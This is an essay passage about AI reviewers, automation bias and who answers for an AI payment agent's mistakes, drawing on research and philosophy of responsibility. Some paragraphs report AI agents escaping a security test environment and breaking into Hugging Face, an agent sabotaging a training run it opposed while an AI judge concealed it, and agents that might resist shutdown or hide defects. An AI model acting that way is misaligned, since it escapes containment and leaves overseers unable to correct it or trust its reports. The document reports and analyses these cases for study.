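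One remedy is to look up the missing fact. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. A payment system could likewise give the agent the date the supplier's bank details last changed, which would have been a warning sign in the fraud described earlier.

Context can also disappear during the work. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment, but the software may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule where the user needs a guarantee. Similarly, a manager who wants to hold a supplier's payments should put a hold on the supplier's account instead of relying on an instruction in a chat.

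*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to review, all written by AI agents for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, using stricter tests and comparisons with the official solutions. The models could read the code, run it and write their own tests. They accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong changes at a low effort setting, depending on the model, and 45% to 51% at a high setting.

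For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, however, the written request may not have called for the behaviour that the stricter test checked. No reviewer could reliably enforce a requirement it never received. Without these 32 changes, the study's results no longer establish that more effort helps. Two of the study's three authors work for a company that develops an AI code review tool, though such poor results do little to promote it. Similarly, if nobody has recorded the supplier dispute mentioned in the previous section, more computing time won't reveal it to a payment agent.

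AI checkers can err towards acceptance or rejection. Across all models and settings, Shen and colleagues' reviewers rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a coding agent that reviewed short, self-contained programs. The agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. Its method may explain these errors. According to the logs, it ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it first replaced the program with its own version and tested only that. A payment agent would make a similar mistake if it rejected a supplier's invoice because its own calculation used a different rounding rule.

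### When the proposer and the checker are alike

An AI checker can also share faults with an AI proposer. The section on approval order covered how these correlated errors affect a team. AI models also often rate their own answers and those of closely related models above other answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it third, the bias is two places. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing better answers doesn't raise a model's bias score.

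All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, even the models whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. The bias was about half as large in simulated patient consultations. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so the bias evidently didn't depend on that information. The measure can't distinguish favouritism from a consistent standard of quality, since a model whose standard is thoroughness will both write thorough answers and rank them highly. In either case, a company that uses the same model to propose and to check gets a lenient check.

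Using a different model from the same developer may not solve this. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of older, openly available models. The judges never saw their own answers, but they still favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than outside judges did. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for people's opinions of the answers. Familiar wording may be part of the reason. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

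Other measurements of self-preference are less uniform. *Play Favorites (2025)* found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but one small Llama model marked its own down. Llama and Mistral models also did not favour answers from their own model families. In *Style, Not Self (2026)*, the clearest case of self-preference in code was Claude Haiku, which chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. The difference disappeared once the researchers standardised the code's style.

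A payment team can easily standardise style by having the proposing agent fill in fixed fields for the supplier, amount, order number and bank details. This leaves little wording that could bias the checker, but it won't help if both models mistake a credit note for an invoice.

A checker from another developer doesn't always help either. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review (2026)* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) as writers and reviewers on 116 programming problems. Reviews improved Codex's drafts but not Claude's, and Claude was the more accurate reviewer. The harmful reviews replaced a working program with one that failed, which is a reason to let a checking agent report a problem with a payment but not change it.

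### What people do when a machine also checks

The clerk may take less care over a proposal because the agent will check it. If the clerk then proposes 200 bad payments a year instead of 100, an agent that accepts 10% of bad payments lets through 20 instead of 10. The manager still receives far fewer than 100, but the agent's error rate alone makes the improvement look larger than it is.

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of double inspection by people, therefore predicted that the first inspector would not loaf if the second could see the first one's work. For the payment team, this suggests recording the errors in each clerk's proposals before anyone corrects them.

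Users of auto mode say they have changed how they work. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer she interviewed runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but still reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at another company has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Gusto engineer who checks sensitive work by hand said that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Anthropic published these interviews to promote the product, so they show what some satisfied customers do but give little evidence of how common it is.

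In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested in a laboratory how people inspect work after a robot has checked it. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and participants moved a small window over them with the mouse to see each part clearly, so the software could record where they looked. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects. The marks were scripted to show every defect for the first three-quarters of the session and then to miss five.

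People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The groups did not differ measurably in how much of the boards they uncovered, how long they searched, or how much effort and responsibility they reported. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people after the robot kept looking but took in less of what they saw. An earlier section suggested measuring effort by counting how often a manager opens the documents. If Cymek and colleagues are right, that count could miss the problem, but planted errors would reveal it.

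Even with this loss, the robot was useful. It marked 91 of the 96 defects (95%), while people alone found about 80%. But people checking after the robot missed an average of 1.7 of the five defects it had missed, about twice the 0.8 expected from how people performed without it. The experiment was small, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction.

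PRAIM found a possible sign of the same effect in real work. Among mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, doctors diagnosed cancer in 20 of 154,891 when at least one radiologist used the AI software, and in 25 of 107,164 when neither did. That is about 13 per 100,000 compared with 23. The radiologists chose which software to use and the numbers are small, so the tag may not be the cause. When they used the AI software, they spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Spending less time is sensible if the tag is nearly always right, but it makes radiologists less likely to notice when it is wrong.

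Some newer results suggest the opposite. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists saw the marks of a first reader, either an AI or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Revealing who had read first raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. The extra corrections were mainly of false alarms, where the AI had marked healthy tissue. These are easier to catch than the errors in Cymek and colleagues' experiment, where people had to find something the robot had not marked. The radiologists had also learned about the AI's common errors beforehand. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, because it raised more false alarms than their colleagues did.

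The partner's reliability also seems to matter. The double-inspection study notes that earlier research did not find loafing when the partner was moderately reliable, and that people sometimes work harder to make up for a weak one. The kind of work probably matters as well. *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026) found that AI did not inherently increase loafing, since most participants used it to develop their own ideas and only some left the effort to it. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) studied a task closer to checking payments, in which teams tried to reproduce published social science results. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors.

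People don't necessarily feel less responsible when they work with an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams (2026)*, participants paired with an AI rated their own responsibility after a team's moral failure higher on average (47.8) than those paired with a person did (40.8). Participants in Cymek and colleagues' study also said they felt responsible, whether or not a robot had checked first. But a manager who feels responsible for a payment may still miss a problem with it.

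## Whether anyone can fairly answer for an AI's approval

Suppose the company lets the checking agent approve payments by itself. A supplier invoices the company €48,000 for machine parts it has not yet shipped. The agent mistakes the delivery note from an earlier order for proof that the parts have arrived, and approves the payment. The supplier then goes bankrupt, and the company gets neither the parts nor its money back. The manager never saw the payment, the developer never wrote a rule that would have allowed it, and the head of finance chose the agent but could not have predicted this mistake.

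In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that in cases like this there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible. Later writers usually present his argument as having three premises.

The first is that responsibility requires control, meaning a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. Matthias explains that with ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

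The second premise is that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns, or enough foresight about what it will do. The programmer of a conventional program can read every instruction in it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its makers can't read as rules, so they have to infer its behaviour from tests. Some systems also keep learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed since it left the factory.

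The third premise is that the machine cannot be to blame. Matthias concentrates on the people involved, but *Instrumental Robots* states it outright: only moral agents can be morally responsible, and most writers on the subject assume that current AI is not a moral agent. If all three premises are true, nobody is responsible for the lost €48,000.

The second premise fits the payment agent only in part. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it, so the company can test the same version on thousands of old invoices, which nobody could do with a lift that changes every week. Matthias also dismissed having an expert verify a machine's decisions, arguing that people build such machines for places where no expert is available. But the payment company had a manager available, and whoever decided that the manager would not look at this payment had control over that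 decision.

### Is it enough to know the risk?

In a footnote, Matthias considers whether statistical knowledge could count as foresight. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out errors and is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". Much of the later dispute is about whether he was right.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure and could not have known it was coming, but knew that one might come and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that someone who freely takes a known risk is responsible for the resulting harm, even without control over the events in between. The head of finance was in a similar position. At the error rate in the earlier examples,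 about ten wrongful acceptances a year were foreseeable, though nobody could have predicted which applications they would be.

This is a good reply on foresight, but the example makes blame look easier to justify than it is, because many people would think the driver's risk unreasonable. Suppose the head of finance had tested the agent, found that it accepted half as many bad payments as the manager did, and switched for that reason. It seems unfair to blame someone for a good decision like this if it happens to turn out badly. The chapter calls the risk-taker only a candidate for punishment, so the risk-taker may deserve none. It also concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

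The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible. If we can't, and blaming the machine isn't fitting either, then it was a mistake to demand someone to blame. Matthias accepts something similar for ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

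Tigard's argument is convincing if the only question is whom to blame. But unlike a sandstorm, the agent's authority to approve payments was the company's choice, and the board can reasonably expect an explanation of that choice even if it was a good one. Someone who is not culpable may still owe others an explanation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* notes that Matthias described a gap in culpability, and that discussions of the gap often overlook how complex responsibility is.

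### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener builds on this kind of obligation and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. His model is Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still be appalled if the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, which means telling them what happened and what care he took, and acknowledging his part in it.

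Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Neither condition requires fault or control over the outcome. The developer, the head of finance and whoever designed the matching of delivery notes meet both conditions, so each owes the board an answer. The answer need not be long or technical. "We tested it on last year's invoices and this never came up" might be enough from the developer, provided it is true.

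Kiener's analysis also applies to the two approval arrangements described earlier. In series approval, the approvers jointly cause the loss from a bad payment. His comparable example is a self-driving car that skids in fog because its software speeds up in a brief clearing and its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but the engineer and the owner must both answer for it.

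In parallel approval, if two managers both accept a bad payment, each has done enough to release it, and each is fully answerable. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that adding another responsible person doesn't reduce the responsibility of the others. But if the AI's acceptance releases the payment before the manager sees it, the manager did not cause its release. On Kiener's account, the manager doesn't have to answer for that approval, even if they would have made the same mistake.

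Kiener argues that when so many people are answerable, asking all of them to answer is impractical, and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. The second claim seems too strong. Kiener himself allows that people may be responsible to different degrees, and that it may be appropriate to approach the most responsible first. If the company can tell who they are, starting with them is not arbitrary.

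Critics may also object that people who complain of a responsibility gap want someone to blame, not just someone who has to answer. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it, and that it is unclear why we would need blame once everyone involved has to answer. If their answers reveal negligence, blame can follow. This reply is plausible for a lost payment, but perhaps less so for a death, where relatives may want more than an explanation.

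Kiener's abundance resembles the older *problem of many hands*, in which many people contribute to a harm and it is unclear how to divide responsibility among them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to determine who was responsible for what.

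A complete record of events would help with the problem of many hands, because it would show how each person contributed to the failure. It would not close Matthias's gap, because he argues that we could know everything everyone did and still find that nobody had enough control. It would probably make Kiener's list longer. The bank-details fraud in the first section is mostly a case of many hands, so a good log would settle much of the argument about it.

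### Agreeing beforehand who will answer

The company could avoid the search by deciding who will answer for the agent before switching it on. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently high-ranking person could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have argued more generally that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that those who design or use a medical AI system can take on responsibility for it, and that patients would lose too much if the technology were rejected to avoid responsibility gaps.

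The main objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that it doesn't have to, because the person was already answerable. Volunteering allows others to hold that person answerable without unfairly singling them out. That works if the head of finance volunteers, but a company could also press a junior clerk to sign as "accountable owner" of an agent the clerk can't adjust or switch off.

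In their account of meaningful human control, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions that help to rule this out. One, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. If the company has a good reason not to pay a supplier, such as an open dispute, the agent should hold the payment. An agent that pays whenever the documents match because nobody has told it about disputes fails this condition, however accurately it matches them.

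*Tracing* requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who designed or uses it and who understands both what it can do and their own moral role in its effects. In the payment team, this person would need to know, for example, that "no problem found" means only that the invoice matches the company's records, which may be wrong. They would also need to know that they answer for the agent's approvals.

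An agent could satisfy both conditions without a person approving each payment, while a manager who clicks "accept" 35 times a day without knowing what the agent checks would not satisfy tracing. The conditions also demand much less than Matthias does. He requires someone who could have predicted the particular error, whereas tracing requires someone who understands what kinds of errors to expect. A company could meet that requirement for a payment agent, but it would still have to decide how much understanding is enough, and whose reasons the agent should track when the company wants to delay a payment that the supplier urgently needs.

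### When the nearest person takes the blame

If nobody arranges this beforehand, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in a passage quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. The operator is blamed for a failure they had limited control over. The *Observer* column *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to Air France pilots, and to the safety driver of an Uber test car.

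An Uber car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed the road with her bicycle on the evening of 18 March 2018. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The agency gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, quotes the agency's chairman as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions at Uber.

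Only the operator, the last link in the chain of responsibility, faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

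It is fair to object that this operator was no scapegoat, since watching the road was her job and she could have put the phone away. Visual Expert, a private accident expert's website, calls the agency's choice of probable cause surprising because the agency accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation, even in fairly short sessions. But the research on monitoring mostly explains why people who are trying to watch miss things, so it is a much weaker excuse for someone who was looking at a phone.

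The operator therefore deserved some of the blame, so the case is not a pure moral crumple zone. But her fault does not reduce Uber's, if Zimmerman is right that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Uber's safety plan depended on her doing something people are well known to do badly, and the company did too little to guard against that weakness. "Moral crumple zone" does fit how blame was assigned afterwards, because the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least influence over how the testing worked.

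A payment manager who watches videos while clicking "accept" is in much the same position as the operator, but one who carefully reads a screen showing only an amount, a name and a green tick could not have spotted the wrong delivery note. Before blaming a manager, the company should find out what they would have seen if they had looked properly, and whether they had time to look. Experiments described in the next section show that people don't necessarily make this distinction when they assign blame.

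### Could the agent answer for itself?

Critics also dispute the third premise, that the machine cannot be responsible. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) sets out ways to hold AI systems responsible, though Tigard admits that they fall short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. *Tragic Choices* reports the philosopher Christian List's related idea that we might treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies. A note in Tigard's paper points out that we already fine companies, although it is implausible that a company feels remorse. To be accountable, the payment agent would have to explain its decisions and bear consequences for them, and people would expect it to do better next time.

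The payment agent can list the documents it compared, probably more completely than the manager could from memory. For Kiener, answering for something means giving one's reasons and acknowledging one's part in the harm, so a list of causes is not enough. The agent could also write a graceful apology, but the company can't check the agent's stated reasons against its weights the way it could check a conventional program against its code, so it can't be sure that those reasons led to the approval. The agent's record is useful mainly as evidence for a person who has to answer to the board.

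**Correction.** An agent may be easier to correct than a person. If the developer fixes the confusion over delivery notes, every copy of the agent improves at once, whereas a company has to train its clerks one by one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that if we blame people only to prevent a repeat, a technical fix can achieve this without blaming anyone. But the developer makes that fix, and repairing an agent does not amount to holding it accountable.

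The company can lower the agent's payment limit, retrain it or switch it off. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that these measures do not work on an agent the way sanctions work on people. People know before they act that they could lose their job or reputation for misusing their authority, and this affects what they do. An agent has no career to protect. It may predict that an approval will lose the company €48,000, but the loss falls on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben says his argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

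The comparison with companies fails at the same point. A fine takes money from a company's owners, who can replace the managers. The payment team could set aside €50,000 to compensate people for losses from its agent's mistakes, but the money would still belong to the company.

One could try to give agents something to lose. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might care about staying in operation and that penalties might then deter them, but he warns that such systems might also resist shutdown or hide their defects. If the payment agent lost some of its authority each time it reported a mistake, it would have a reason to stop reporting them. People have the same incentive, but an agent that handles 10,000 payments a year and writes its own log has more opportunity to act on it.

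DeBardeleben uses a July 2026 incident to illustrate the danger of blaming the system. AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no person directed each step. But OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability and draws attention away from these choices.

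DeBardeleben also considers the objection that none of this is new, since we already hold the people and companies that make and use autopilots accountable, not the autopilots themselves. He largely agrees, but points out that penalizing the company after a failure doesn't stop the agent beforehand. The company has to turn its own accountability into controls that work before the money leaves, such as narrow permissions, reversible payments, and a reviewer other than the agent that proposed the action.

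A second AI may not be a good enough reviewer. DeBardeleben cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. These tests also complicate his claim that most current systems have no lasting interests, since an agent that sabotages work it opposes is acting on something like a preference. Such a preference does not give the agent a personal stake in the outcome, but the company can't assume that an agent with nothing to lose will do as it is told.

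## How to measure each member's share of responsibility

Kiener's suggestion of approaching the most responsible people first works only if the company can tell who they are. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for this. Most measure how much a member's action affected the outcome, not whether the member did anything wrong. A high score is therefore a reason to ask someone for an explanation, but not yet a reason to blame them.

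### Who could have stopped the payment?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a member's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before this member's act becomes decisive. An act is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. Someone whose act did not contribute to the outcome at all scores 0.

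Suppose the clerk proposes a bad payment, and the AI and the manager both accept it. In series approval, where both must accept, any of the three could have prevented the loss without anyone else changing their decision, so each scores 1. In parallel approval, where one acceptance is enough, the AI could have prevented the loss only if the manager had also rejected the payment, and vice versa, so each scores 1/2. The clerk still scores 1, because without a proposal there would have been nothing to approve.

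Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the score to find out how well a system tolerates faults. The company can do this by scoring approvers on bad payments that the team stopped. An approver who scores 1 on such a payment is a single point of failure. Suppose the AI and the manager both reject a bad payment. In series approval, either rejection would have been enough to stop it, so each approver scores 1/2, and the team could have tolerated a mistake by one of them. In parallel approval, the payment would have gone out if either had accepted it, so each scores 1.

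### Dividing one loss among several members

The company can't use these scores to divide a loss because they add up to 3 in the series example and 2 in the parallel one, rather than 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group.

If the members join a group one at a time, and everyone in the group does whatever would help to stop the payment, at some point a new member makes the group able to stop it. A member's *Shapley share* is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which that member is the one who does so.

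In series approval, whoever joins first can stop the payment alone. Each of the three members comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each has a share of 1/3. In parallel approval, the clerk can stop the payment alone, but the AI and the manager can do so only together.

| Order of joining | Who makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Clerk, AI, manager | Clerk |
| Clerk, manager, AI | Clerk |
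| AI, clerk, manager | Clerk |
| Manager, clerk, AI | Clerk |
| AI, manager, clerk | Manager |
| Manager, AI, clerk | AI |

The clerk's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and the AI and the manager have 1/6 each. If the company divided the €48,000 loss in these proportions, the clerk's department would pay €32,000, and the manager's department and whoever runs the AI would pay €8,000 each.

The two measures differ because the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group in which a member is needed, while the Shapley share takes every group into account. Suppose a manager can hold a payment only if the AI or a bookkeeper has recorded a doubt about it, and all three let a bad payment pass. Each needed one other member to act for the payment to be held, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the manager belongs to both pairs that could have held the payment, while the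 AI and the bookkeeper belong to one each, so the Shapley shares are 2/3 for the manager and 1/6 for each of the others.

Shapley shares also shrink as the team grows. If the company added ten more checkers in series and they all accepted the bad payment, the manager's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/13, even though the manager could still have stopped it alone. The manager's degree of responsibility would stay at 1, which fits Zimmerman's view that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. In parallel approval, however, a second acceptance cuts the first approver's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, which conflicts with that view.

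Baier and colleagues intend their shares for comparing members within one case, not for comparing cases or teams. A company could reasonably use them to divide a fixed cost. To compare two approval arrangements or look for weak points, it should use the degree of responsibility.

Both measures also depend on what the others would have done. Suppose that in parallel approval the manager always copies the AI's verdict. The AI could then have stopped the payment alone, because the manager would have rejected it too, but the manager could not have, because the AI's acceptance would still have released it. By Baier and colleagues' definition of causal responsibility, the clerk and the AI now have 1/2 each and the manager has none. A manager could therefore avoid a share of the responsibility for the loss by giving up independent judgment, which is a good reason not to base bonuses or warnings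 on these shares.

### What each member could be expected to know

The scores so far are the same whether a forged email deceived the clerk or the clerk helped to write it. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person knew before acting. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

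Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

In the earlier example of series approval, 10 of the 8,920 payments that reach the manager are bad. If the manager knows only this, the degree of blame for accepting a bad one is about 0.001. But suppose that the manager should have opened the supplier file and that it showed a recent change of bank details that made fraud 30% likely. The degree of blame is then 0.3 if it is based on what the manager should have known. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court might use either standard, and their formula doesn't determine which is right. The company would have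 to decide beforehand whether opening the file is part of the manager's job.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. To attribute responsibility for each error, they ask whether the person would have made the same mistake when deciding alone, and whether the AI referred the case.

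If the person would have got the case right, the error was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases are responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake and the AI referred the case, the person is responsible. If the AI did not refer such a case, Qi and colleagues still assign responsibility to the AI and the designer. Referring it would not have changed the result, but they hold that an AI should always consider whether a person could help.

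They tested the method using a set of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 that the simulated doctor would also have made. The AI had referred only 2 of those 85 cases to the simulated doctor. The method therefore assigns 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and the designer of the referral rule, and 2 to the doctor.

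More than half of those 156 errors would have happened even if the AI had referred the case. A purely causal measure would assign no responsibility for failing to refer those cases. Qi and colleagues' rule makes sense if the company wants its AI to ask for help with cases it can't handle well, since the designer can't know in advance which referrals will be useless. But a designer who is held responsible for every error on unreferred cases, and for none on referred ones, has an incentive to make the AI refer everything. The manager would then be back to reading 35 payments a day. Qi and colleagues account for cost savings when they judge a whole system, but not when they assign responsibility for a particular error.

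The experiment also provides little evidence about real doctors, because it used a neural network in place of one. In a real payment team, the company would rarely know what the manager would have decided about a payment the manager never saw. It could estimate this using the random sample of payments suggested earlier.

### How much of the decision comes from the person

The formulas above apply to a single event whose details are known. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that someone designing a system needs to know the person's average contribution over many future decisions, which can go either way. They measure it with information theory. When a person decides after receiving a system's verdict, the person's responsibility is

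H(X|Y)/H(X)

where X is the person's decision and Y is the system's verdict. H(X) is the *entropy* of the decision, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is beforehand. A decision that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains on average once we know the system's verdict. The ratio is therefore the part of the decision that we can't predict from the system.

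With the acceptance rates used earlier and one bad payment in a hundred, the manager's decision under blind review has an entropy of about 0.491 bits. Knowing the AI's verdict reduces this only to 0.489 bits, so the manager's responsibility is over 99%. If the manager copies the AI half the time, the entropy is 0.492 bits and knowing the verdict reduces it to 0.363, so responsibility falls to 74%. If the manager always copies the AI, the manager's responsibility is zero.

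The company could calculate this from a log of both verdicts, without knowing which payments were bad. But for the same reason, the measure reflects independence rather than quality. A manager who rejected one payment in ten at random would score 100%. For a manager who accepts everything, both entropies are zero and the ratio is undefined, so the measure fails for routine approval, the case that worries companies most. Planting errors among the payments would identify both managers.

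The 2018 model predicts a person's responsibility by assuming they know how accurate the system is and make the best use of its advice. Douer and Meyer applied it to autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low, even when the person formally has a major role. This is because someone who sensibly relies on a much better system adds little of their own.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments. Students at Tel Aviv University played factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but some were shorter than good ones. A red or green signal showed whether a computer had classified the item as defective. Students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for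 accepting a defective one.

In the first experiment, with 60 students, the researchers adjusted the overlap so that half of the students could classify about 69% of items correctly without help and the other half about 87%. Every student worked with a weak system and a strong one, which were also about 69% and 87% accurate. In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two strong systems. One balanced the two kinds of error as the students did. The other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it also gave a red signal for 65% of good items.

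| Student and system | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Student's own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak student, strong system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak student, strong system with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

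The model correctly predicted that people contribute less as the system gets better and more as they get better themselves. It also correctly predicted that weak students would rely mostly on their own judgment when a strong system raised too many false alarms. But when weak students used a strong system with the same priorities as theirs, they contributed nearly four times as much as the model predicted. The same thing happened in the second experiment.

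When weak students worked with a strong system in the first experiment, their extra contribution made their decisions worse. They distinguished good items from bad ones less well than the system did alone, so they would have done better to follow its signal every time. A larger human share is therefore not a goal in itself.

The students' ratings followed the measured values closely, which suggests that people have a fairly good sense of how much they contribute. But these ratings came from questions about how much the students had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. The students separately rated whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, even those who had used the strong system gave this an average rating of 4.3 or 5.0 out of 7, depending on their own ability. People can apparently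 regard someone as responsible even when they accept that the person contributes little.

### How people judge a person and an AI

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. The match seems less close when a person shares the work with an AI.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys. In each one, a woman called Jane and an AI shared the driving but failed to reach her workplace on time. Jane knew which roads were closed, and the AI knew where traffic was heavy. At some point the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and Jane decided. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible Jane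 and the AI each were for the delay.

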